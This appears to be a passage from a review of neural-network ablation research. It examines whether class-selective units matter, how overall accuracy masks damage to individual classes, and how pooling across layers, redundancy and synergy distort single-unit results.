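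The 200 networks fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly. That weakens the evidence somewhat, since two clusters can produce a strong correlation between any two quantities that differ between them, but the team also saw the relationship within clusters. A bigger problem is that they deliberately varied the learning rate to get a range of test errors, and the learning rate may affect generalization and robustness separately.

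The team next asked whether the area under the curve could replace a held-out test set. In an MNIST network, the area began to shrink at the point in training where the training and test losses began to diverge, the usual sign of overfitting. They then trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

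As a practical test, Morcos and colleagues repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. This found the best combination 13% of the time and one of the best five 83% of the time, against about 2% and 10% for a random pick. On average, the chosen network was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the best. The method is therefore good at avoiding bad settings but usually misses the best one. They presented this as a proof of principle and said that more complicated datasets would need separate tests.

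Later researchers have used related measures to predict generalization, with some success. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) deleted individual weights, smallest first, and recorded the smallest fraction a network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. This fraction was highly predictive of generalization across a large set of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and predicted it better than existing measures of how flat the loss is around the trained weights. It also shrank as networks got wider, correctly predicting that wider networks would generalize better. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) stays closer to the original method. It ablates units cumulatively, once from most to least active and once in the reverse order, and uses the resulting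 curves to estimate generalization.

The area under the curve doesn't track performance exactly, though. *AL2* (2020), which introduces a training penalty on activations, compares two networks trained with dropout, one with the penalty and one without. They performed similarly, but the network with the penalty had the larger area.

Robustness to removal in a finished network is also distinct from robustness during training. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) removed feature maps at several points while networks trained on CIFAR-10. They defined stability as the share of test accuracy that remained after each removal. Less stable pruning tended to produce more accurate final networks, with a correlation between stability and final test accuracy of −0.73 for a VGG network and −0.43 for a ResNet.

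Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that pruning works like noise that the network has to learn to withstand. The benefit remained when they later put the removed parts back, but making already very disruptive pruning more disruptive produced worse networks. The result doesn't contradict the 2018 finding, which concerns damage after training. But it means that a correlation between robustness and generalization doesn't by itself justify protecting a network from damage during training.

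### What dropout and batch normalization do

Morcos and colleagues argued that a memorizing network can get around dropout, which seems to discourage reliance on single units, by copying each piece of information to several units. The network needs only enough copies for the information to survive the dropout rate used in training. If an experimenter removes more units than that, no copies are left.

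The 2018 experiments included networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Whether trained on correct or shuffled labels, the networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so their robustness seems to come mostly from what they had learned rather than from dropout.

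Batch normalization had a more general effect, making CIFAR-10 networks consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation. In networks trained without it, a large fraction of feature maps had a high selectivity index. Batch normalization greatly lowered the index and raised the mutual information between feature maps and classes. The maps were therefore more informative, but each one spread its information over several classes. This result led the team to ask whether highly selective feature maps are useful to a network.

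### Selectivity and damage inside a network

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in networks trained on correct labels and compared the resulting change in test loss with each unit's selectivity index.

On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of ablating it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. The networks had 256 hidden units in two layers of 128, so a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

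The CIFAR-10 figure pools all the layers, and units in different layers differ in more than selectivity. When the team calculated the correlation for each layer separately, early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative relationship and later layers showed none. Most of the selective units are in the later layers, so the negative figure is weak evidence about the "cat neurons" that had first attracted attention.

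Mutual information, which is also high for units that separate groups of classes, was no better a predictor overall. The very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network showed signs of a relationship, but it was not consistent.

The team also compared selectivity with the summed size of a feature map's filter weights, which pruning research had found to be a good indicator of importance. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. This evidence is indirect because it depends on how well weight size indicates importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* found that the largest tenth of weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the tenth that most affected accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance. That study ranks individual weights, though its title calls them neurons,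 so it doesn't show that the summed weights of a whole filter are an equally poor indicator.

Redundancy limits what all of these single-unit results can show. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two units together could do more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately, because some features were present in more than one unit.

Removing components one at a time can miss backups, which take over when other components fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backups in the language model GPT-2-small. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranking components by the damage from removing each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement value. A ranking based on removing components together scored at least 0.941. The 2018 experiments don't measure whether selective units in image classifiers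 have more backups than unselective ones. If they do, single ablations will understate the selective units' role.

### Are selective units harmful?

Morcos and colleagues suggested from these results that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful* to network performance", but the results don't imply this. Their reasoning was that networks that rely less on single units generalize better, that batch normalization improves generalization and lowers both this reliance and selectivity, and that selective units are no more important than others.

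A network can have selective units without relying on any single one. A network with five identical detectors for each class would be as selective as possible, yet it would still work after losing any one unit. A network could also rely on single units without being selective, for example if every unit responded to half the classes and none were duplicated. Evidence that networks relying on single units generalize badly therefore doesn't show that selective networks do.

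The batch normalization result links lower selectivity with better generalization, but batch normalization also changes many other things. Lower selectivity might be why these networks generalize better, or it might be a side effect with no influence on accuracy.

The single-unit results fit the suggestion that selective units are harmful even less well. If they were harmful, removing them should lower the loss. A correlation near zero means only that selective units matter about as much as the rest. Even a correlation of −0.428 could occur if every unit were useful but the selective ones were less so. The two lines of evidence also come largely from different layers. For the comparison with shuffled labels on CIFAR-10, the team ablated feature maps only in the last three layers, while the negative correlation comes mostly from the early layers.

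Morcos and colleagues wrote that further work was needed to establish whether selectivity helps or harms, and noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for visual features. In their blog post, Morcos and Barrett left out the suggestion that selectivity could be harmful and wrote only that selective neurons are no more important than others. Their data support that narrower claim for overall performance, but Zhou and colleagues soon objected that overall performance can hide severe damage to one class.

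### Deleting selective units from AlexNet and VGG-19

A more direct test of harm is to look for selective units whose removal improves the network. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) ran this test on AlexNet and VGG-19, both pretrained on ImageNet, in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. They focused on the two large fully connected hidden layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. The convolutional networks in the 2018 experiments had no such layers.

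They deleted a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero. With a ReLU, this is equivalent to clamping the unit's output to zero for every image. They then measured the percentage change in the loss on 5,000 images, five from each class. They measured selectivity with the same index as before and with a sparseness score, which is high if a unit responds to only a few of the images, whatever their class.

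Deleting a typical unit made the network slightly worse. The median increase in loss was 0.053% in AlexNet's fc6 and 0.064% in its fc7, with smaller figures for VGG-19. The more selective a unit was, the less damage its deletion did:

| Layer | Correlation of damage with selectivity index | Correlation of damage with sparseness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
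| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

This confirms that selective units aren't especially important to overall performance, but it differs from the 2018 results on where the relationship appears. Morcos and colleagues found it only in early layers. Kanda and colleagues found a clear negative correlation in fc6, near the top of the network, and negative correlations in most of the convolutional layers. They thought differences in network design or training might explain the discrepancy.

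Some deletions improved the network. Deleting one fc6 unit in AlexNet with a selectivity index of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting a less selective unit, with an index of 0.71, raised it by 0.293%. Of the 2,048 fc6 units with above-median selectivity, 597 (29%) lowered the loss when deleted. Deleting any one of the others raised the loss or left it unchanged, so even in this layer most of the more selective units were not harmful overall.

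The improvements are also hard to interpret as better classification. Kanda and colleagues used the five images from each class on which the networks did best, so there was little room for more correct answers. A fall of 0.05% in an already low loss mostly means that the network assigned very slightly higher probabilities to answers that were already correct. "Less selective" is also a relative term here. The median index in AlexNet's fc6 was 0.90, and the example unit with an index of 0.71 still responded about six times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. Kanda and colleagues acknowledged that "relatively non-selective" might be a better name for such units.

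Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once to test whether a layer works best with only its less selective units. They divided each layer at its median selectivity index, held the number of units at 1,000, and varied the proportion from each half. They then measured how often the correct class was among the network's five most probable answers. Layers with both kinds of unit did better than layers with only one kind, and the result was the same when they used sparseness instead of the selectivity index or moved the dividing line. This is good evidence against treating all selective units as dispensable, though the networks had learned with all their units present.

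Kanda and colleagues also measured the change in loss on each class for the 597 selective units whose deletion had helped. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss on the class it responded to most and lowered it on the others. VGG-19 showed a similar pattern. A unit can therefore be useful for its own class and still look useless, or even harmful, when the loss is totaled over a thousand classes.

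## Damage to individual classes

Zhou and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2018, soon after the first ablation results appeared. They agreed that removing one selective unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, but found that it could eliminate a large share of the correct answers for one or two classes.

They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, which has 365 types of scene. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then tested the network on images held back from training, 200 per class for Places and 50 for ImageNet.

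The main example is a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer (conv5) that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

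### How a large loss disappears in the average

When every class has the same number of test images, the overall accuracy drop is the average of the drops for the C classes:

overall drop = (drop on class 1 + drop on class 2 + … + drop on class C) / C

For the bed unit, youth hostels and bedrooms together account for (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, of the 0.2-point fall. Smaller losses on other classes, partly offset by a few gains, make up the rest.

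The more classes there are, the less a loss on one of them changes average accuracy. A 50-point loss on a single class lowers overall accuracy by 0.14 points on Places and 0.05 points on ImageNet, but by 5 points on CIFAR-10. Averaging can therefore explain why selective units looked unimportant in the ImageNet network that Morcos and colleagues tested. It is a weaker explanation for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where redundancy may matter more, because ruining one class out of ten would have noticeably worsened the overall result unless other classes gained.

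Accuracy on other classes sometimes improves. Zhou and colleagues saw slight improvements in a few classes after each removal and found no meaningful connection between those classes and the removed unit. Leavitt and Morcos point out that such gains can offset the losses and leave overall accuracy unchanged. The gains probably occur because a classifier assigns each image exactly one top class. Without its bed unit, the network labels fewer images "bedroom", so some images that it had misclassified as bedrooms are labeled correctly. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) suggests that these gains might be useful for pruning.

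### How common the damage is

Units like the bed and waterfall units are not rare. Zhou and colleagues removed every unit in three of AlexNet's convolutional layers, one at a time, and recorded each unit's max class accuracy drop, the most that removing it lowered accuracy on any one class. No removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. But in conv5, the largest max class accuracy drop was 50 points, and more than half of the units had a drop above 10 points.

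They also removed conv5 units cumulatively, choosing at each step the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on a given class the most. They repeated this for every class and averaged the results. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Since the average class started at about 50%, removing ten of the 256 units eliminated roughly four-fifths of its correct answers. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

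The 40-point figure is probably somewhat too high. Zhou and colleagues seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images, so some of the chosen units may have mattered for those 200 images by chance and would matter less for new ones. The random removals don't correct for this, because nobody selected those units for the damage they did.

### Selectivity and the two kinds of damage

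In AlexNet trained on Places, removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as in the 2018 experiments, but did more damage to the class it affected most. Zhou and colleagues recorded accuracy drops as negative numbers, so selectivity correlates positively with their figures for overall accuracy and negatively with those for the worst-hit class. Class correlation, which measures how closely a unit's activation follows the network's confidence in a class, showed the same pattern. So did overlap with a labelled concept, though its link to class damage was weaker. Removing units with larger weights did more damage both overall and to the worst-hit class.

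The two results are compatible because the overall drop measures total damage, while the max class drop also depends on how concentrated the damage is. Suppose removing unit X lowers accuracy by 1 point on each of 365 classes, while removing unit Y lowers it by 40 points on one class and doesn't affect the others. X has an overall drop of 1 point and Y of 0.11, but Y's max class drop is 40 times as large. An engineer shrinking the network to save memory would do better to keep X, unless the network needs to recognize the one scene that depends on Y.

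Researchers disagree about how well selectivity predicts class damage. Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the 2018 experiments, put it at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units. They report that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant. Knowing that a unit is selective is therefore not enough to conclude that any class depends on it.

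The class that loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed isn't always the one the unit prefers. To test how well a unit's responses predict the worst-hit class, Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three copies and used it to predict the worst-hit class for each unit in the other two. Predictions were right 38.08% of the time when based on the unit's selectivity for each class, 38.28% when based on class correlation, and 38.67% when based on overlap with concepts. With 512 units in the test, these scores differ by at most three units, which is too small a difference to rank the three measures. All three did far better than random guessing among 365 classes, which would be right 0.3% of the time, but they were still wrong for most units.

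The mismatch may arise partly because many of these units detect objects rather than scenes. Both youth hostels and bedrooms contain beds, and how much removing the bed unit damages each class depends on what other evidence the network can use to recognize that class.

### Could the worst-hit class be an accident?

The maximum class accuracy drop is the largest of hundreds of estimates, each with some random error. The largest estimate tends to be one that random error has inflated, so the measure is biased upward. Even a unit with no real effect on any class will appear to damage one.

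A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that removing a unit changes a share f of a class's answers from right to wrong and an equal share from wrong to right, so that the true drop is zero. With n test images, the measured drop then has a standard deviation of about

√(2f/n)

If f is 1% and n is 200, this is 1 percentage point. The largest of 365 such estimates will typically be about 3 points, or about 7 if f is 5%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce drops above 10 points in more than half of the units, and it can't plausibly produce a drop of 50. ImageNet results are less reliable because each class has only 50 images and there are 1,000 classes to search. With f at 1%, the largest apparent drop would typically be between 7 and 8 points.

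Zhou and colleagues did not correct for this bias directly, but they ran a comparison that has nearly the same bias. They rotated a layer's activation space at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated the space back. If x is the list of the layer's activations and r is a random direction of length 1, the result is

x′ = x − (r · x) r

This removes the activations' component along r. Ordinary ablation is the special case where r points along a single unit's axis. For both random directions and single units, the researchers looked for the worst-hit class among the same classes and images. If the upward bias were the only reason for large class drops, removing random directions should have produced them too.

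Removing single units produced larger max class drops than removing random directions, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last group of layers in ResNet18. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy slightly more, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified the scale of their graph a thousandfold to show it. Class-specific information therefore aligns with individual units to some extent.

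The gap between single units and random directions may come partly from removing a larger signal rather than a more class-specific one. A random direction mixes all the units in a layer, so its activity varies by about the average amount, whereas some single units vary much more. The comparison is also between units and mixtures of units, so it doesn't show that selective units matter more than unselective ones. Separate evidence that the worst-hit class isn't accidental is that a unit's responses predict it better than chance, which they wouldn't do if the class came out worst through random error.

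### Batch normalization and channel dropout

How much removing one unit damages a class depends partly on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, accuracy stayed similar, but removing a single unit did less damage to the class it affected most. This fits the earlier finding that batch normalization makes feature maps less selective. The result also means that a network can be about as accurate when its class information is less concentrated in single units.

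Channel dropout, which switched off a random half of the conv5 feature maps at each training step, had a larger effect. Max class drops were much smaller for all conv5 units than without dropout, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Max class drops were larger in the layer below, which had no dropout, possibly because some of the specialization had moved there.

Under Network Dissection, far fewer conv5 units matched a labelled concept in this network than in the original. Keeping several copies of each detector therefore can't be the only way the network adapted to dropout, because five copies of a bed detector would count as five matching units. The network seems to have spread the information over units that have no simple description.

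### The twenty units behind one scene

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, followed up the greedy removals with a more careful design. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Places. For each class, they used training images to rank the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on that class. They then removed sets of units and measured the effect on separate validation images, so a unit that ranked highly by chance could not inflate the result.

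They scored each class by how well the network separates it from all the others, giving both sides equal weight so that guessing yields 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
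| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, the fall from 81.4% to 53.5% means that it went from recognizing about 63% of ski resorts to about 7%. Keeping only the 20 most important units preserved most of the network's ability to recognize ski resorts but destroyed nearly all of its ability to recognize other scenes.

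The result for ski resorts was typical. On average across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its two-way score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The lists of 20 units for different classes overlap. The layer has 512 units and the 365 lists have 7,300 entries in total, so the average unit is on about 14 lists. Removing the ski resort units also reduced accuracy on other scenes. Ski resorts make up 1/365 of the test images, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points, but it fell by 0.7.

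Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes, while units important to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. A snow detector, for example, is easy to describe and useful for several kinds of scene. This supports studying single units, but it doesn't give class selectivity a special role. Bau and colleagues chose their sets of units by how much damage removing them caused, not by a selectivity score, so their experiment shows that a class depends on a small number of units but not that those units are the selective ones.

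Further evidence came from adversarial attacks, which don't remove any units. An attack makes tiny changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it, for example as a bedroom instead of a ski resort. In 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had shown to be important to the original class or the wrong one.

### Lesions of face, body, scene and word units

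Some regions of the brain respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and damage to one of these regions can impair recognition of one kind of thing and spare the rest. Several research groups have looked for the same pattern in artificial networks by removing all the units selective for a category at once, which they call a lesion. Removing the units together also makes it less likely that similar units will compensate for the loss.

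Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs with a form of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell images apart without labels. The training pushed the network to give similar outputs for two distorted copies of the same photograph, and kept the parts of its output from duplicating each other.

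The researchers identified selective units with a set of images that neuroscientists use to locate category-selective regions in the brain. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more strongly to faces than to each of the other types: bodies, scenes, objects, words and scrambled images. They treated each position in a feature map, rather than the whole map, as a unit. To test recognition, they trained a layer of weights on top of the network to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class was among its top five predictions 61.5% of the time on average.

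They then set all the face-selective units in every layer to zero, measured the change for each class, and repeated this for the other three categories. ImageNet has no class for faces, but removing the face-selective units strongly affected several dog breeds and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The ten most damaged classes lost an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene-selective units instead improved the same ten classes by 2.4 points. The researchers picked the ten classes with one set of images and measured the damage with another, so choosing the worst results did not inflate the measured damage.

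Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from one lesion was almost uncorrelated with the damage from another (average correlation 0.02). Classes that normally activated the removed units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. When the researchers instead removed random groups of units of the same size from each layer, this correlation was nearly zero.

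This is probably the clearest evidence that units identified by their selectivity, rather than by the damage caused by removing them, matter for particular classes. But it concerns groups of units selective for broad categories, so it doesn't show that a single unit selective for one ImageNet class is important. The researchers also penalized large weights in the added layer, which encourages each class to depend on few units, but they got the same results without the penalty.

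*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained to recognize both faces and objects developed separate groups of units for the two tasks, even though nothing in the design required it. It also reports that other visual categories separated to varying degrees.

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, re-examined one of these networks, a VGG-16 trained to identify 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. They defined face units as the 20% of feature maps in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harmed face recognition, and defined object units in the same way. Removing the face units lowered face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%, and removing the object units lowered object accuracy from 52.34% to 21.19%.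 Large losses are unsurprising because they selected the units whose removal did the most damage. Face accuracy of 30% is still far above chance for 1,714 people, so the other units carried a good deal of information about faces.

Miao and Dobs then retrained the damaged network. Training that included faces brought face accuracy back to its original level or higher, even with the face units switched off throughout. The same happened when they permanently removed both the face units and the object units. The original network depended heavily on its face units, but a network with the same design could do without those particular ones. Miao and Dobs did not check whether new face-selective units had formed elsewhere, so the recovered network may still have needed specialized units.

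### Transformers and models trained on captions

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, but many newer image models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through components called attention heads. In tests on these models, damage is also concentrated on particular classes, though the tests often involve removing something other than a single unit.

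*From Concepts to Components* (2025) looks for the attention heads most closely tied to each ImageNet label in the transformer ViT-B/32. It reports that intervening on just three heads could disable recognition of one label while leaving the others largely intact. Most of these heads were in the final layers. Some other labels were also damaged, and the researchers think these were similar to the target. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces connected groups of neurons that respond to the same concept. In transformers, removing these groups lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that the chains of neurons that most influence a transformer's answer tend to be similar for images of the same class.

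CLIP, a model trained contrastively to match photographs with their captions, may spread its class information more widely. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that CLIP has a larger proportion of category-selective neurons than a ResNet, but that their selectivity is weaker. If damage increases with selectivity, as it does in AlexNet, removing one of these neurons should reduce accuracy on any one class less than removing one from the ResNet.

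Overall accuracy can hide improvements as well as damage. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes removing features from CLIP, where a feature is a direction in activation space found by a second network. Removing selected features from one layer raised overall accuracy from 68.81% to 70.07%, but raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 22.43% to 36.6%. Removing random features from that layer left the worst group's accuracy unchanged. This was the best result from 12 layers and three sets of features, and some other combinations lowered the worst group's accuracy to about 19%.

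A test closer to the lesion studies used a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet, with similar units near each other as in the brain. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the model's image-processing part impaired face recognition, while suppressing regions selective for other categories did not have the same effect. Artificially activating the face-selective units biased the model towards reporting a face whatever the image showed. Ablation can't provide this kind of evidence because it only shows what happens when a signal is missing.

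Results from audio models are more mixed. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied an audio transformer trained without labels. They searched its nearly 37,000 neurons for ones that were active on many recordings from a few classes and on few recordings from the rest. They then set small groups of these neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random neurons.

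Removing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed it only slightly on the others. Kawamura and colleagues report that removing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz did not lower accuracy on either genre, but improved it on country and pop. They suggest that the model had misclassified some country and pop recordings because it relied too heavily on these neurons. Accuracy on classical and jazz was 100% before the removal, so the model's confidence on those genres may have dropped substantially without causing any errors.

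## Comparing units across layers and in groups

Two choices in the 2018 experiments could hide a real link between selectivity and importance. The main correlations pool units from all layers, although layers differ in both selectivity and fragility. The experiments also remove only one unit at a time, which could miss the importance of units that share information.

### How pooling layers can reverse a correlation

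Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises toward the output in both their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. But in all three of their networks, ablating a unit in an early layer did more harm than ablating one in a later layer. This may be partly due to layer size. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 feature maps in its first layer and 512 in its last, so one map is a much larger share of the first layer.

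Suppose a network has two layers of three units each:

| Layer | Selectivity of each unit | Accuracy lost when each is ablated (points) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 | +1 |
| Both together | all six | all six | −0.76 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit always matters more. Across all six units, however, the correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.76, or −0.54 using ranks, as Morcos and colleagues did. The correlation's sign comes from multiplying each unit's difference from the average selectivity by its difference from the average damage, then adding up the six products. The total is −2.6, with +0.4 from differences within the layers and −3.0 from the difference between the two layers' averages. The pooled correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between the layers. Statisticians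 call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

If you know a unit's selectivity but not its layer, the pooled figure is a sound basis for guessing that removing a less selective unit does more damage. But claiming that selectivity itself has little to do with importance requires comparing units in the same layer.

Removing units doesn't do less damage in deeper layers in every network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that removing groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a tenth of a layer at a time, did the most damage in two of the later convolutional layers. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, found that the later layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 could each lose at least 60% of their filters without affecting accuracy, but that in ResNets the deeper layers were more sensitive to pruning than the early ones. The bias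 from pooling units across layers probably varies a good deal between networks.

### Ranking units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues tested the effect of pooling directly. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing images in the same format as MNIST's digits) and CIFAR-10. The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the CIFAR-10 networks had four layers of 250 or 500 units. Each result is an average over 50 networks, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

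They ranked the units by entropy, mutual information and KL selectivity, then ablated them cumulatively, starting from either end of the ranking. If a measure reflects importance, ablating low-ranked units first should do less damage than ablating in random order, and ablating high-ranked units first should do more.

When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together by mutual information, ablating the least informative units first did more damage than ablating units at random. The difference was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout. With dropout, most units in the first layer had less mutual information than any unit in the second, so this order removed most of the first layer before any of the second. Accuracy collapsed as the number of ablated units approached 100, the size of the first layer. The second layer's informative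 units remained, but they received almost no input.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units in each layer separately, the effect reversed in ReLU networks. Ablating units with low mutual information generally did less damage than random ablation, and ablating units with high mutual information did more.

The reversal is clear for mutual information but not for KL selectivity, the closest of the three measures to the selectivity index. In the pooled MNIST ranking, ablating units with low KL selectivity first did slightly less damage than random ablation, so there was no negative relationship to reverse. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, ablating units with high KL selectivity was very harmful, but starting with the low-scoring units was also worse than random ablation.

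Inactive units also account for some of the positive relationship. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units seemed to be active. Ablating those 70 left the network unable to classify, and ablating the other 180 had a negligible effect. In such a layer, any score that ranks inactive units lowest would predict the effect of ablation well.

The relationship was very weak in networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and inconclusive in networks trained with batch normalization. The networks with batch normalization withstood random ablation better, and the order of ablation made little difference.

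### How much of the 2018 result survives

Amjad and colleagues explain the apparent conflict with the 2018 findings as Simpson's paradox. This explanation is reasonable for MNIST, where Morcos and colleagues found a pooled correlation close to zero in a fully connected ReLU network. They show layer-by-layer results only for their two convolutional networks.

Simpson's paradox doesn't explain the results for the convolutional networks, because it would require a positive correlation within layers. Morcos and colleagues found a negative correlation in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network and none in the later layers. The convolutional networks used batch normalization, one of the conditions under which Amjad and colleagues also found no clear relationship.

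In fully connected layers, deleting more selective units doesn't reliably do more damage. Kanda and colleagues compared units within AlexNet's fc6, a fully connected ReLU layer, and found that deleting the more selective ones did less damage. They used the selectivity index and single deletions on ImageNet, whereas Amjad and colleagues used information measures and cumulative ablation on much smaller problems. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has tested them separately.

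So pooling can make informative units look less important than they are, and Amjad and colleagues are right that researchers shouldn't compare these scores across layers. But the selectivity index's poor performance in convolutional networks does not depend on pooling.

### Redundant units and synergistic units

Comparing units within a layer still leaves the problem that they are removed one at a time. Amjad and colleagues describe two simple cases in which a score for a single unit is bound to be misleading.

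Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, with equal numbers of each, and gets them all right. Two of its units are duplicates that output 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog, so each has a selectivity index of 1. The network labels a photograph "cat" if either unit is active. Ablating one unit changes none of the labels, but ablating both makes the network label every photograph "dog", and accuracy falls to 50%.

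In the other version, each unit is active on half the cats and half the dogs, and the network outputs "cat" when exactly one of the two units is active (an "exclusive or"). Each unit's average response is the same for both classes, so its selectivity index is 0. Its mutual information with the class is also 0, yet the two units together determine the class. Clamping one unit to zero makes the output depend only on the other, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

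A researcher who pooled these four units would find that removing either selective unit does no damage, while removing either unselective unit does as much damage as possible. The selective units are redundant because they are duplicates. The unselective units are synergistic, meaning that together they provide information that neither provides alone.

Amjad and colleagues suspected both redundancy and synergy in their networks. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, they had to ablate about 250 of the highest-ranked units to destroy classification, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. In the first layer, units varied a lot but had little mutual information individually, and ranking them was hardly better than ordering them at random, which suggests synergy.

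### Removing pairs and groups

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* looks for redundancy by removing units in pairs. The small network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and classified 94.6% of MNIST test digits correctly. Removing one unit in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined recognition of 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing a different one lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly by ruining recognition of 1s. Four of the 20 units made little difference.

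The researchers then removed those first two units together. The network had still recognized 6s after losing either unit alone, but now it misclassified more than half of them. Removing other pairs also did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Gains could exceed the sum too. Removing one pair improved accuracy on 5s by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for removing the two units separately.

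Removing two units can cause this excess damage even if they don't carry the same information. Each removal might reduce the correct digit's lead over the second-highest-scoring digit, with the answer changing only when both removals together eliminate that lead. Whether or not the units share information, single ablations understate how much the network depends on the pair.

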